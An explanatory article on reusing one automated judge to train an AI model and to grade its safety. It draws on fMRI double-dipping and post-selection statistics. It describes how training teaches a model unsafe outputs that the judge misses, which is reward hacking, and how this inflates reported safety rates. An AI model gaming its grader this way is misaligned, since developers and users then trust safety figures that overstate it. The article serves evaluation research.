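# When the same judge trains an AI model and measures its safety

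## How one judge comes to both train a model and grade it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing. Developers then train it to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. This second stage often requires a grade for each response the model writes. In a training run that Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, the model writes 32 responses to each of 64 prompts at every step, so 2,048 responses need grades before the model changes at all. (The run used science questions, but safety training can work the same way.) People can't grade that quickly, so developers use another model to do it.

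Any automated scorer of this sort is a judge. Developers also need judges after training, to label thousands of test responses so they can report how safe the model has become. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of safety judges, describes language models as the default scorers in safety evaluation. The most convenient judge is often the one used in training, because it's already running, reflects the developer's own safety policy, and may well be the most accurate judge the team has.

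During training, the model learns what this particular judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. A better score from the same judge afterwards reflects both real improvement and adaptation to those mistakes.

The training judge gives the scores that shape the model, and the measuring judge gives the scores that the developer reports. Judge reuse means that the two are the same or closely related. Some teams also check the training judge against a reference judge, which is a stronger or separate judge, or a panel of judges, that they keep out of training. The reference judge makes mistakes too, so its verdicts are not ground truth.

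### Three kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge in common use is the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. It learns from pairs of responses with the better one marked. If the two responses score a and b, the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so the scale has no natural zero. A reward model can therefore rank responses, but somebody has to pick a cut-off before it can produce an "unsafe rate".

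Safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, return a label instead. These three are language models that their developers fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to sort text into safe and unsafe according to a fixed list of harms. The line between safe and unsafe is partly a choice. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. The same classifier can therefore give two different unsafe rates for the same responses.

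The third kind is an ordinary language model given a prompt that contains grading instructions, the user's request and one or more responses. The model writes out a verdict. Depending on the instructions, it may pick the better of two responses or use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it scores one at a time. A developer can change what a prompted judge rewards just by editing the prompt.

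The categories of classifier, reward model and prompted judge overlap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers models that label content under whatever written policy the user supplies, which makes them part classifier and part prompted judge. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, in which the training signal comes partly from a reward model with access to the written safety policies. All of these judges turn a response into a score and repeat some of their mistakes, which matters more for the problem of judge reuse than their type does.

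### From a score to training pressure

A score changes a model only when somebody uses it to decide which responses the model should give. There are five usual ways to do that.

The most direct way for a judge to train a model is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores them, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The simplest reward in the Qwen3Guard report is 1 if the classifier labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

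Suppose a judge scores eight responses to a dangerous request, giving five a 1 and three a 0. The average is 0.625. Many current methods compare each response with its group, so each of the five counts as 0.375 better than average and the update strengthens all of them. If one of the five is unsafe and the judge missed it, the update strengthens it as much as the four safe ones. Over thousands of updates, a way of writing unsafe responses that the judge reliably misses can spread. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits the spread but doesn't distinguish the missed response from the safe ones.

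In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the user receives the one the judge scores highest. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the judge's mistakes still reach the user, and more often as n grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a model's responses to some request are unsafe but the judge scores them above all the others. The user would see one of these unsafe responses 2% of the time with one response per request, about 28% of the time with the best of 16, and about 73% with the best of 64.

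Judges can also produce preference labels by picking the better of two responses, and the developer saves these picks as training data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, contrasts two ways of using such AI feedback. In the older method, the picks train a reward model, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. The paper's own method feeds a language model's grades into reinforcement learning more directly. Other methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves. Reuse of a judge is harder to spot in the older method because the judge plays no part in the final training run, even though the reward model has picked up the judge's mistakes from its labels.

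Data filtering is the fourth route. A developer generates many responses, keeps the ones that the judge scores well, and fine-tunes the model on those. Keeping only the top scorers is usually called rejection sampling. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives one training example for every prompt. Keeping the five best scores overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Under the second rule, the judge influences which prompts the model trains on as well as which responses. If the judge scores one kind of prompt too generously, that kind will take up more of the training data.

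Finally, developers can use the judge to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, picked its fine-tuned model by reward-model score on a validation set, meaning prompts set aside for such decisions. This should usually fit the model to the judge less than reinforcement learning does, because the judge chooses among a handful of finished models instead of steering thousands of updates. It is also easy to forget because it doesn't feel like training.

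One project can use the same judge in several of these ways. InstructGPT's reward model later supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In the setup of *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), one reward model first filters the fine-tuning data and then provides the reinforcement learning reward. A paper that says only "we trained with judge X" can therefore leave out much of X's influence.

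### Degrees of judge reuse

Reuse comes in degrees. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, sort the ways in which a model that writes training data can be related to the judge that later grades the result: the two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to one family. Their categories carry over to a training judge and a measuring judge with a few additions. Roughly from closest to most distant:

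1. Both jobs go to the same weights with the same grading instructions.
2. The weights are the same, but the instructions or the cut-off differ. A developer might train on a rubric and then ask the same model for a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict.
3. One judge descends from the other, either as a fine-tuned copy or because it learned from the other's outputs. A small, cheap judge that learned to imitate a large one falls here, even if only the large one does the reporting.
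4. The judges are separate models that learned from the same labels. If the people who wrote the labels overlooked some kind of harm, both judges will tend to overlook it.
5. The judges come from one model family, such as two sizes of Qwen, with similar architecture and overlapping training text.
6. The judges are unrelated models that follow the same grading instructions.

If a rubric gives credit for a safety warning at the top of a response, any judge that follows the rubric faithfully will give that credit, even when the rest of the response explains how to do the dangerous thing. Switching to a different judge model doesn't fix this, because the mistake is in the rubric.

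Real projects often fit more than one item on the list. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as both a training judge, one of several, and the evaluator, then had a model from another family regrade the saved responses with the same grading prompt. The Qwen team kept Qwen3Guard out of its safety evaluation "to mitigate risks of metric hack" and reported results from a larger Qwen model and from WildGuard, an outside classifier.

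The order of the list is only a rule of thumb. Two judges that share nothing on the list may still make the same mistakes, since most language models learn from much the same internet text. Two models from one family may also disagree quite often. Researchers have to measure how far two judges' mistakes overlap.

### Sampling noise and stable judge error

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for a response as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise. The same split works for the average score that a developer reports for a whole model:

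reported score = true quality + stable judge error + sampling noise

True quality is what the developer wants to know, such as the share of the model's responses that are safe. Stable judge error comes from mistakes the judge makes repeatedly on a certain kind of output, such as passing harmful advice whenever it is written as fiction. Sampling noise comes from chance in which prompts the test included and which responses the model wrote. A prompted judge may add to this noise, since it may have graded a few responses differently on another day.

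Noise in a judge's scores averages out over many prompts, and using four times as many cuts its typical size in half. Lambert mentions a common trick that helps with one part of the noise, setting a prompted judge's temperature (the randomness in its wording) to zero. Bhattarai and colleagues show that scoring M equally weighted criteria divides the variance of the judge's noise by M, provided that the errors on different criteria are independent. They add that "systematic or correlated judge errors do not average away". For example, a judge that always passes harmful fiction will still pass it at temperature zero, however many prompts are used.

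Stable error cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if it stays the same size. If a judge always made a model look two points safer than it is, the measured gain would be correct. But the size of the error depends on what the model writes. A model that seldom writes fiction, for example, gives the judge few chances to be wrong about fiction. Training on the judge's score can change what the model writes, and it favors outputs that the judge scores as safer than they are. So the reported gain equals the true gain, plus the growth in stable error, plus some noise.

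Two different problems follow, and they need different repairs.

Selection on sampling noise is the easier problem to fix. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, all with a true unsafe rate of 10%, and an accurate judge grades each on its own set of 200 prompts. By luck alone, the best-looking checkpoint will show an unsafe rate of around 7%. If the developer picks that checkpoint and reports the 7%, the figure understates the true rate because the same data was used both to choose the checkpoint and to measure it. Brain-imaging researchers call this mistake double dipping. To fix it, the developer can have the same judge grade the chosen checkpoint on 200 fresh prompts. The new estimate will be 10% on average, because the earlier luck doesn't carry over.

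Adaptation to stable judge error is harder to detect. The model has shifted toward outputs that the judge scores too generously. It will produce such outputs on new prompts too, and the same judge will overrate them again. Lambert makes a similar distinction between overfitting and over-optimization. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones, so testing it on new examples reveals the problem. An over-optimized model has become better at earning high scores from the judge, even on new examples, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

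Researchers routinely set some prompts aside before training, which protects against memorization and lucky draws. It does not protect against the judge's repeated mistakes if the same judge both trains the model and marks the held-out prompts. In the run by Bhattarai and colleagues, one judge supplies the reward, scores the held-out questions used to decide which checkpoint to report, and grades the final test split. They acknowledge that held-out reward "does not by itself rule out judge-specific reward hacking", and they also test the model on four benchmarks that are scored with answer keys instead of a judge.

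Reward hacking here means raising the training judge's score without the improvement that the score is supposed to track. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition for a whole training run, which requires the bias term to grow while true quality stays flat or falls. A reported gain can be inflated well before a run meets that definition.

### An invented example with 1,000 responses

This example uses made-up numbers and leaves out sampling noise so that the effect of stable error is easy to see. A model answers 1,000 requests, and 200 of its responses are unsafe. The judge flags 180 of those, misses the other 20, and raises no false alarms.

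Most people would be happy with this judge's scores on two standard measures of quality. Its sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe outputs that it flags, is 90% (180 out of 200). Its specificity, the share of truly safe outputs that it passes, is 100%.

The developer now trains the model against the judge. Of the 180 flagged responses, 121 become safe and 9 stay unsafe and flagged. The other 50 change but are still unsafe, and the judge no longer flags them. Training never penalizes the 20 unsafe responses that the judge missed from the start, so they stay the same.

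| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Unsafe and missed | 20 | 70 |
| All unsafe responses | 200 | 79 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 18% | 0.9% |
| True unsafe rate | 20% | 7.9% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | about 11% |

Training cut the model's true unsafe rate by 12.1 percentage points, well over half its starting value. But the developer reports a fall of 17.1 points, to under 1%, when the true rate is almost nine times the reported one. In the formula's terms, stable error made the model look 2 points safer than it was before training and 7 points safer afterwards. The 5-point increase comes from 50 responses that are still unsafe but that the judge no longer flags. Although the report is badly wrong, the run as a whole doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because true quality rose.

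Testing on new prompts wouldn't correct the reported rate of 0.9%, because on another 1,000 requests of the same kind the judge would still flag about 9 responses and miss about 70. Using 100,000 responses instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error (the typical size of the sampling noise) from about 0.3 percentage points to about 0.03, but the rate would still leave out the responses the judge misses.

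Sensitivity fell even though the judge's weights and instructions stayed the same, because it also depends on the outputs, and training removed mostly those the judge could catch. Some of this fall would have happened even if the model had found no new way past the judge. If all 171 responses that were no longer flagged had become truly safe, 29 unsafe ones would remain and the judge would flag 9 of them, giving a sensitivity of 31%. A sensitivity figure from before training is therefore a poor basis for correcting the later score with human labels. Dividing the later score of 0.9% by the old sensitivity of 90% gives 1.0%, far below 7.9%.

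*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that a score like this one, from the rubric used in training, is "guaranteed to rise" and does not by itself show whether the model improved. "Guaranteed" seems too strong, because training runs do fail, and in the example about 70% of the reported gain was real. But the developer can't learn that from the judge. The judge's measured rate would have been 0.9% whether all 171 responses had become safe, for a true rate of 2.9%, or all had changed into unsafe forms that it misses, for a true rate of 20%. Somebody has to check the responses that the judge passed to find where the true rate falls in that range.

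## What brain-imaging research found about selecting and testing on the same data

Brain-imaging researchers face a larger version of the problem of picking the luckiest of ten checkpoints and reporting its score, because they choose among tens of thousands of measurements at once. In 2009, two papers showed that many of these researchers had been selecting and testing on the same data. The debate that followed included simulations, literature counts, a survey and several rounds of replies.

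### Voxels and regions of interest

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and takes a reading from all of them every two or three seconds. One image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). Meanwhile, the volunteer goes through several conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at houses, usually over several separate recordings, called runs.

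Nobody can interpret 100,000 separate results, so researchers often analyze only a selected group of voxels, called a region of interest. They can choose the region from anatomy alone, such as the amygdala in every volunteer, or from the activity data, by keeping the voxels that responded more to faces than to houses. Choosing from activity data is risky because every reading is part signal and part noise, and a voxel whose noise happened to favor faces is more likely to be selected. If the researcher then uses the same data to measure how strongly the region responds to faces, that noise is counted as part of the response.

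Selecting and testing on the same data is called double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed its effects by running two common kinds of analysis on data for which they already knew the right answer.

### Decoding a task from random numbers

Decoding means guessing what a person was seeing or doing from the pattern of activity in part of the brain. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, that part carries information about what the person was seeing or doing. In the experiment that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The experiment tested whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, reflected the kind of object, the judgment task, or both.

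The team used all the runs to select every voxel in the area that showed a difference between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then used the odd-numbered runs to compute a typical pattern for each condition, and matched each pattern from the even-numbered runs to the typical pattern it resembled more. The matches were right more than 90% of the time for both the kind of object and the task, compared with 50% for guessing between two conditions.

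When the team replaced the scans with random numbers, they got equally high accuracies, even though the test runs were separate from the training runs. Random numbers contain no information about pictures or tasks, so the choice of voxels must have produced the whole result.

If the data contain only noise, a voxel's difference between two conditions in the odd runs is unrelated to its difference in the even runs, so the two differences have the same sign half of the time. This changes if we keep only the voxels whose difference across all runs passes at p < 0.001, because a difference that large almost always requires both halves to have the same sign. With normally distributed noise and equal halves, the signs match in more than 99% of the voxels that pass. The odd runs then seem to predict the even runs very well, because the even runs helped to choose the voxels.

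When the team chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the task on the real scans. Accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75% but remained significant. Double dipping had created the task result and exaggerated the object result, and readers couldn't have told from the original scores which of the two was false.

*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, reports a similar result from a simpler simulation. The simulation generated 20,000 random features for each of 160 imaginary people, who were split into two arbitrary groups. Test accuracy was 91% when features were chosen using the full data, but between 45% and 56% when they were chosen using only the training data.

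Simulations like these show that a method can produce an impressive result from noise alone, but not how much of a particular published result is noise. That depends on how strong the real signal was, how many voxels the researchers chose from and how noisy the scans were.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend checking an analysis by running it, including every selection step, on random numbers or on data from a place where researchers expect no effect. *Voodoo and circularity errors* (Vul and Pashler, 2012) describes an early case. One team had reported that individual voxels in face-selective parts of the brain had stable preferences for various kinds of picture. Critics then applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity and found a similar variety of stable preferences. An effect in the nasal cavity exposes a faulty analysis, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that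 finding no effect there doesn't prove an analysis sound.

### A true difference of zero

In the decoding example, the team chose voxels by a lenient rule. Their other demonstration used a strict rule and a region that really was active. They simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels, in which a block of 100 responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, and then added noise. To locate the block, they searched the whole brain for voxels that responded more to A than to D, properly correcting for the number of places searched. The search found the block but got its edges slightly wrong, including some inactive voxels and missing some active ones.

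They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B, although the true difference was zero. Over 100 repeats, the test was significant at the 0.05 level 20 times and at the 0.01 level 9 times, compared with about 5 and 1 for a valid test. Selecting voxels that responded more to A than to D had favored those where noise raised the response to A, and the same noise made A look stronger than B.

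This distortion is much milder than the one in the decoding example. The search accepted only connected clusters of voxels, which leaves less room for fitting noise than choosing scattered voxels freely. Still, a researcher who expected a false alarm in one test in 20 would have got one in every five tests, even though the region was real and the search was statistically correct.

A higher threshold for selecting voxels wouldn't fix the estimates either. Vul and Pashler point out that it reduces false alarms but exaggerates the surviving effects even more, because a voxel then needs more noise in its favor to pass.

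### When selection does no harm

Selecting data can be valid, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues require the result to be statistically independent of the selection rule under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect doesn't exist. When there is no effect and the experiment is repeated many times, selection should not change how likely each result is. If it does, the ordinary significance test is no longer valid. Choosing the amygdala from an anatomical scan easily meets this requirement, because a voxel's position is unrelated to its noise.

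Selecting voxels on one comparison may bias a test of another, even when the two seem unrelated. Researchers write a comparison, or contrast, as a list of weights. For conditions A and B, the overall response A + B has weights (1, 1), and the difference A − B has weights (1, −1). The two lists are orthogonal because multiplying them term by term and adding gives 1 − 1 = 0. Choosing voxels with a strong overall response would therefore seem not to favor either condition.

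It can, however, if the experiment has more data for one condition than for the other. Suppose there are 150 trials of A and 50 of B, and each trial has independent noise with variance σ². The average for A then has variance σ²/150 and the average for B has variance σ²/50, three times as much. The covariance between the sum and the difference of the two averages is

Var(A) − Var(B) = σ²/150 − σ²/50 = −σ²/75

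In this example, the selection measure, A + B, and the result, A − B, have a correlation of −0.5 even in pure noise, because B is the less certain average. Voxels that pass the selection by chance will mostly do so because noise raised B, so A − B will come out too low. With 100 trials of each condition, the covariance is zero and it is safe to select and test on the same data.

In general, the requirement is sᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹t = 0 instead of sᵀt = 0, where s and t are the weights for selection and testing, and X is the table that records which condition was on at each moment. Meeting this requirement can still leave a small bias in a single person's scans, because fMRI noise at one moment resembles the noise a moment later.

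The policy that Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest follows from the criterion:

1. Consider whether a map of the whole brain, corrected for the number of places tested, can answer the question without any selection.
2. If selection is necessary and the researcher can demonstrate independence, use all the data for both steps.
3. Otherwise, select on one part of the data and test on another. Cross-validation, which rotates the parts so that each serves as the test set once, makes better use of the data, but the researcher has to choose the region again in every rotation.
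4. As a last resort, publish the biased result with a clear mark on it.

The noise in the two parts must also be independent. Assigning alternate images to each part would not achieve this, because images taken two seconds apart share much of their noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest dividing the data by whole scanning runs instead.

### How common double dipping was

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*) published in 2008. They found at least one non-independent analysis in 57 papers (42%). Another 20 gave too little detail to judge.

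The 42% figure measures how common the practice was, so it doesn't mean that 42% of brain-imaging findings are wrong. The team counted a paper even if its one faulty analysis had no bearing on its main claim. They could not assess how large the distortions were, and they say they don't think all of these papers are wrong in their main claims.

### Correlations in social neuroscience

Vul and colleagues came to the problem from results that looked too good. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of .88 between activity in part of the brain and distress at social rejection. Another had reported .96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech. Noise in the measurements should make correlations this high rare:

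observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it. Vul and colleagues put it at about .8 for personality scales and .7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce, on average, a correlation of just under .75 (they use .74 as the ceiling). A small study can exceed the ceiling by chance, but the literature contained many correlations above it.

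The team collected 55 articles that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and personal traits. The methods sections were often too brief to show how the correlations were calculated, so the team emailed the researchers to ask how they had chosen their voxels and whether they had used the same data to compute the correlation. Researchers replied about 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, they had computed the correlation separately in every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high enough, and reported the correlation for only those voxels.

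A procedure like this almost always gives a high correlation. When Vul and colleagues simulated it with pure noise for 10 people and 10,000 voxels, they got correlations of around .8. With only 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above .7 to pass their threshold of p < .01, so every correlation that passed was high. For their survey, they got better information by asking the papers' authors than they could have from reading the published methods. But the sample contained only articles that reported correlations of this kind, so 28 out of 53 isn't an error rate for social neuroscience as a whole.

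The paper had circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and some replies were angry. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), objected that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid single-step way to find regions reliably linked to a trait. They said the survey had asked only how researchers plotted their data afterwards. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), called the argument overstated and its valid points already familiar. They also thought that asking authors to retract or restate results cast unfair suspicion on sound methods of inference.

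These objections support the existence of a link, but not its reported size. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that every commentator, including the defenders, accepted that the correlations were inflated. The remaining disagreement was over whether anybody had treated the correlations as measures of strength. Vul and colleagues quoted a 2005 paper that had done so by comparing the 74% of variance explained by a brain measure with the 16% explained by a questionnaire. Whatever the intent, readers will naturally take a correlation of .88 as a strong relationship.

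Yarkoni raised a different objection in *Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009), agreeing that the correlations were inflated but blaming mainly small samples and strict thresholds. Suppose the true correlation is .4 and a study tests 20 people at p < .005, in a region chosen entirely from anatomy. Only correlations of about .6 or more will be significant, and in Yarkoni's simulation the significant ones averaged .69. So choosing the region independently doesn't prevent inflation if researchers pay attention only to significant results. Vul and colleagues replied that small samples and non-independence make each other worse, which seems right, since both inflate correlations by favoring lucky results.

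Of the 78 correlations above .74 in their sample, Vul and colleagues traced 66 to non-independent analyses. This links the method to the suspicious results, but measuring how much it inflated any one correlation requires reanalyzing the raw data. Vul and colleagues knew of one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about .81 fell to about .56. The relationship seems to be real but about half as strong as it first appeared, explaining 31% of the variance rather than 66%, though one reanalysis can't show how large the inflation was in other studies.

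Critics and defenders later wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* together (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less common, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size. They disagreed on whether such estimates should ever be published, even with a warning.

### Whether practice changed

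By 2012, Vul and Pashler, two of the original critics, had the impression that the biased correlations had become quite rare and that speakers who mentioned them usually added a disclaimer. That is encouraging, but it isn't a count. They also reported that reanalyses of old data were still "exceedingly rare", and the only one they could name was Poldrack and Mumford's. Most of the raw data still existed, but individual researchers had little to gain from correcting their own published findings.

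Ten years after the original papers, Button's *Double dipping revisited* (2019) concluded that double dipping was still happening. One obstacle to ending it was sample size. The average fMRI study in 2015 had only 19 participants, so splitting the data left little for either selection or testing. Another was that a researcher can pick a seemingly independent selection rule after seeing which one gives an interesting result. Registering the analysis plan in advance prevents this, but Button found only 102 fMRI-related registrations since 2013 on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, compared with about 26,000 fMRI articles published over the same period.

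Reviews of narrower topics have kept finding the mistake. *From brain to education through machine learning*, a review of attempts to predict reading and number skills from brain scans, found that 15 of 30 studies using regions of interest chose the regions using the same data they used for prediction. The review *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* identified at least three studies that selected features on the whole sample, and several more where it was unclear whether they did. In *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 imaging studies of language recovery, circular choices of region were among the most common of the major flaws classed as miscellaneous. The practice therefore persisted in parts of the literature, but none of these reviews repeats the count of the five journals, so they can't show whether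 it became less common overall.

### Where the comparison with AI judges stops

Some of this applies directly to AI evaluation. A developer who uses all the prompts to choose a checkpoint or cut-off, and only afterwards sets some aside as a "test set", repeats the mistake in the decoding example.

The comparison with brain imaging fails when the judge makes the same error consistently. In their answers to common questions, Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that two data sets can be independent even if they share the same volunteers, experiment and measurement technique, as long as their noise is separate. That definition is right for the problem they were solving. But suppose a scanner had a fault that made one spot light up whenever a volunteer saw a face. A second set of runs would have new noise but the same fault. The spot would be selected using the first set and confirmed using the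 second, and the researcher would report a face-selective region that doesn't exist. Similarly, testing an AI model on new prompts won't expose the judge's consistent errors if the same judge grades the answers.

In the joint article of 2010, the researchers agreed that new runs from the same volunteers are enough to support a claim about those volunteers, but that a claim about people in general needs new people. By the same reasoning, new prompts are enough to support a claim about how a model scores with one judge, but a claim that the model is safer needs evidence that doesn't depend on that judge.

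A model also adapts to its judge during training, whereas choosing a voxel doesn't change what the voxel does. A researcher choosing voxels can therefore only pick up errors that are already in the data.

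## Statistical theory of estimates made after selection

Choosing a checkpoint because it scored well raises the same statistical problem as choosing a voxel in a brain scan because it responded strongly. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1940s. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of current methods, quotes Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community." Several methods can now correct for the luck in selection, but they usually produce wider intervals or lead to a worse choice.

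### Why the best score is too high

Suppose that checkpoint k has a true safe rate μₖ and a measured score Yₖ, which equals μₖ plus noise that averages zero. The developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score. On average,

winning score ≥ true rate of the best checkpoint ≥ true rate of the chosen checkpoint

The first inequality holds because the highest score is never below the score of the truly best checkpoint, and that checkpoint's score is right on average. The second holds because no checkpoint is truly better than the best one. So the winning score tends to be too high even though each score is unbiased. This is called the winner's curse, and the argument holds for any kind of noise, independent or not.

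The size of the exaggeration depends on the number of checkpoints and the noise in their scores. If 20 checkpoints are all truly 90% safe and each is scored on its own 500 prompts, the standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the highest score will average about 90 + 1.87 × 1.34 = 92.5%.

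The usual 95% confidence interval also fails after selection. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score and should contain the true value in 95% of repeats. A single score is too high for its interval to reach the true value 2.5% of the time. If 20 checkpoints have the same true value, the interval around the best score contains that value only if none of the 20 scores is that high. The probability of this is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

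| Equally good checkpoints | Average score of the best | How often its 95% interval contains the true 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 95% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 88% |
| 20 | 92.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 8% |

Selection distorts estimates most when the checkpoints are equally good. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest, it wins nearly every time, so luck has little influence on the choice. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% intervals for the winner contained the true value less than 1% of the time when all the candidates were equal, 78% when the differences were moderate, and 89% when they were large. Late checkpoints from one training run are often close to equal, so coverage for the chosen checkpoint is probably nearer the low end of this range.

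### Why shared prompts shrink the effect

Developers normally test all their checkpoints on the same prompts, which makes the exaggeration smaller. If the prompts happen to be easy, every checkpoint scores too high, but none gains an advantage over the others. Only luck that differs between checkpoints can change which one is selected.

If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the expected exaggeration for the best of 20 is

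1.87 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Suppose each checkpoint fails about 50 of the 500 prompts, and any two checkpoints have 40 of those failures in common. The correlation is then (0.08 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.78, and the best checkpoint scores about 91.2% on average instead of 92.5%. If all 20 failed the same prompts, they would tie, and choosing the best would not exaggerate its score. The luck that checkpoints share still affects the score, but it's ordinary sampling noise, as likely to make the score too low as too high.

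In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) use a similar formula to study how far a developer's best model variant leads a fixed competitor. In their scenarios, picking the best of 27 correlated variants requires the same statistical threshold as picking the best of between 5 and 19 independent ones. They base the correction on the lowest correlation between any two variants, because an average correlation could hide one unusual variant that gives the developer an extra chance at a lucky score.

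The correlation also has to be calculated for the score used in the ranking. In one family of fine-tuned Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.46 for that score, but 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions. The score was an equally weighted average of two tests. The smaller test contained only 9% of the questions, but its results were so much noisier that it contributed about 91% of the variance. For the 20 checkpoints above, the estimated exaggeration would be 0.8 points with a correlation of 0.90 and 1.8 points with a correlation of 0.46. Safety scores that average a large test set with a small one could have the same problem.

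### Intervals that allow for any selection rule

One way to protect an interval from selection is to widen every candidate's interval until there is a 95% chance that they all contain their true values. With 20 independent checkpoints, each interval must extend 3.02 standard errors on either side of its estimate instead of 1.96, or 4.1 points instead of 2.6. The developer can then pick any checkpoint for any reason.

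In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) applied this idea to regression, where an analyst predicts an outcome from several variables and often decides which ones to keep after looking at the data. A variable's coefficient means something different depending on which other variables are in the model, so with ten variables the analyst could be choosing among up to 5,120 different coefficients. Berk and colleagues find a multiplier K such that, with 95% probability, all the estimates are within K standard errors of their targets. This guarantee holds whichever coefficients the analyst selects, because their errors can't exceed the largest error among all the coefficients.

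The analyst doesn't need to describe the selection rule or even have one. The guarantee covers formal procedures, judgments made from a graph and later changes of mind. Berk and colleagues argue that this is valuable because researchers probably look at their data more often than they report.

The guarantee requires wider intervals. Depending on how the variables are related, the multiplier can grow as slowly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of variables, or as fast as the square root of the number itself. The theory also assumes normal errors of equal size, and the guarantee holds only if the analyst lists everything that might have been selected. For checkpoints, a longer list adds fairly little width. If the developer also considered three cut-offs for each of the 20 checkpoints, there would be 60 candidates, but the multiplier would rise only from 3.02 to about 3.3.

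### Whether the interval is right for this winner

A 95% simultaneous interval contains the winner's true value at least 95% of the time, averaged over all the candidates that might win, but it may do so less often when a particular candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate was truly four standard errors better than the others. Their 90% simultaneous intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall. The intervals always contained it when the best candidate won, but only 81% of the time when another candidate won by luck. A developer who picked the wrong checkpoint would therefore also be more likely to get a misleading interval.

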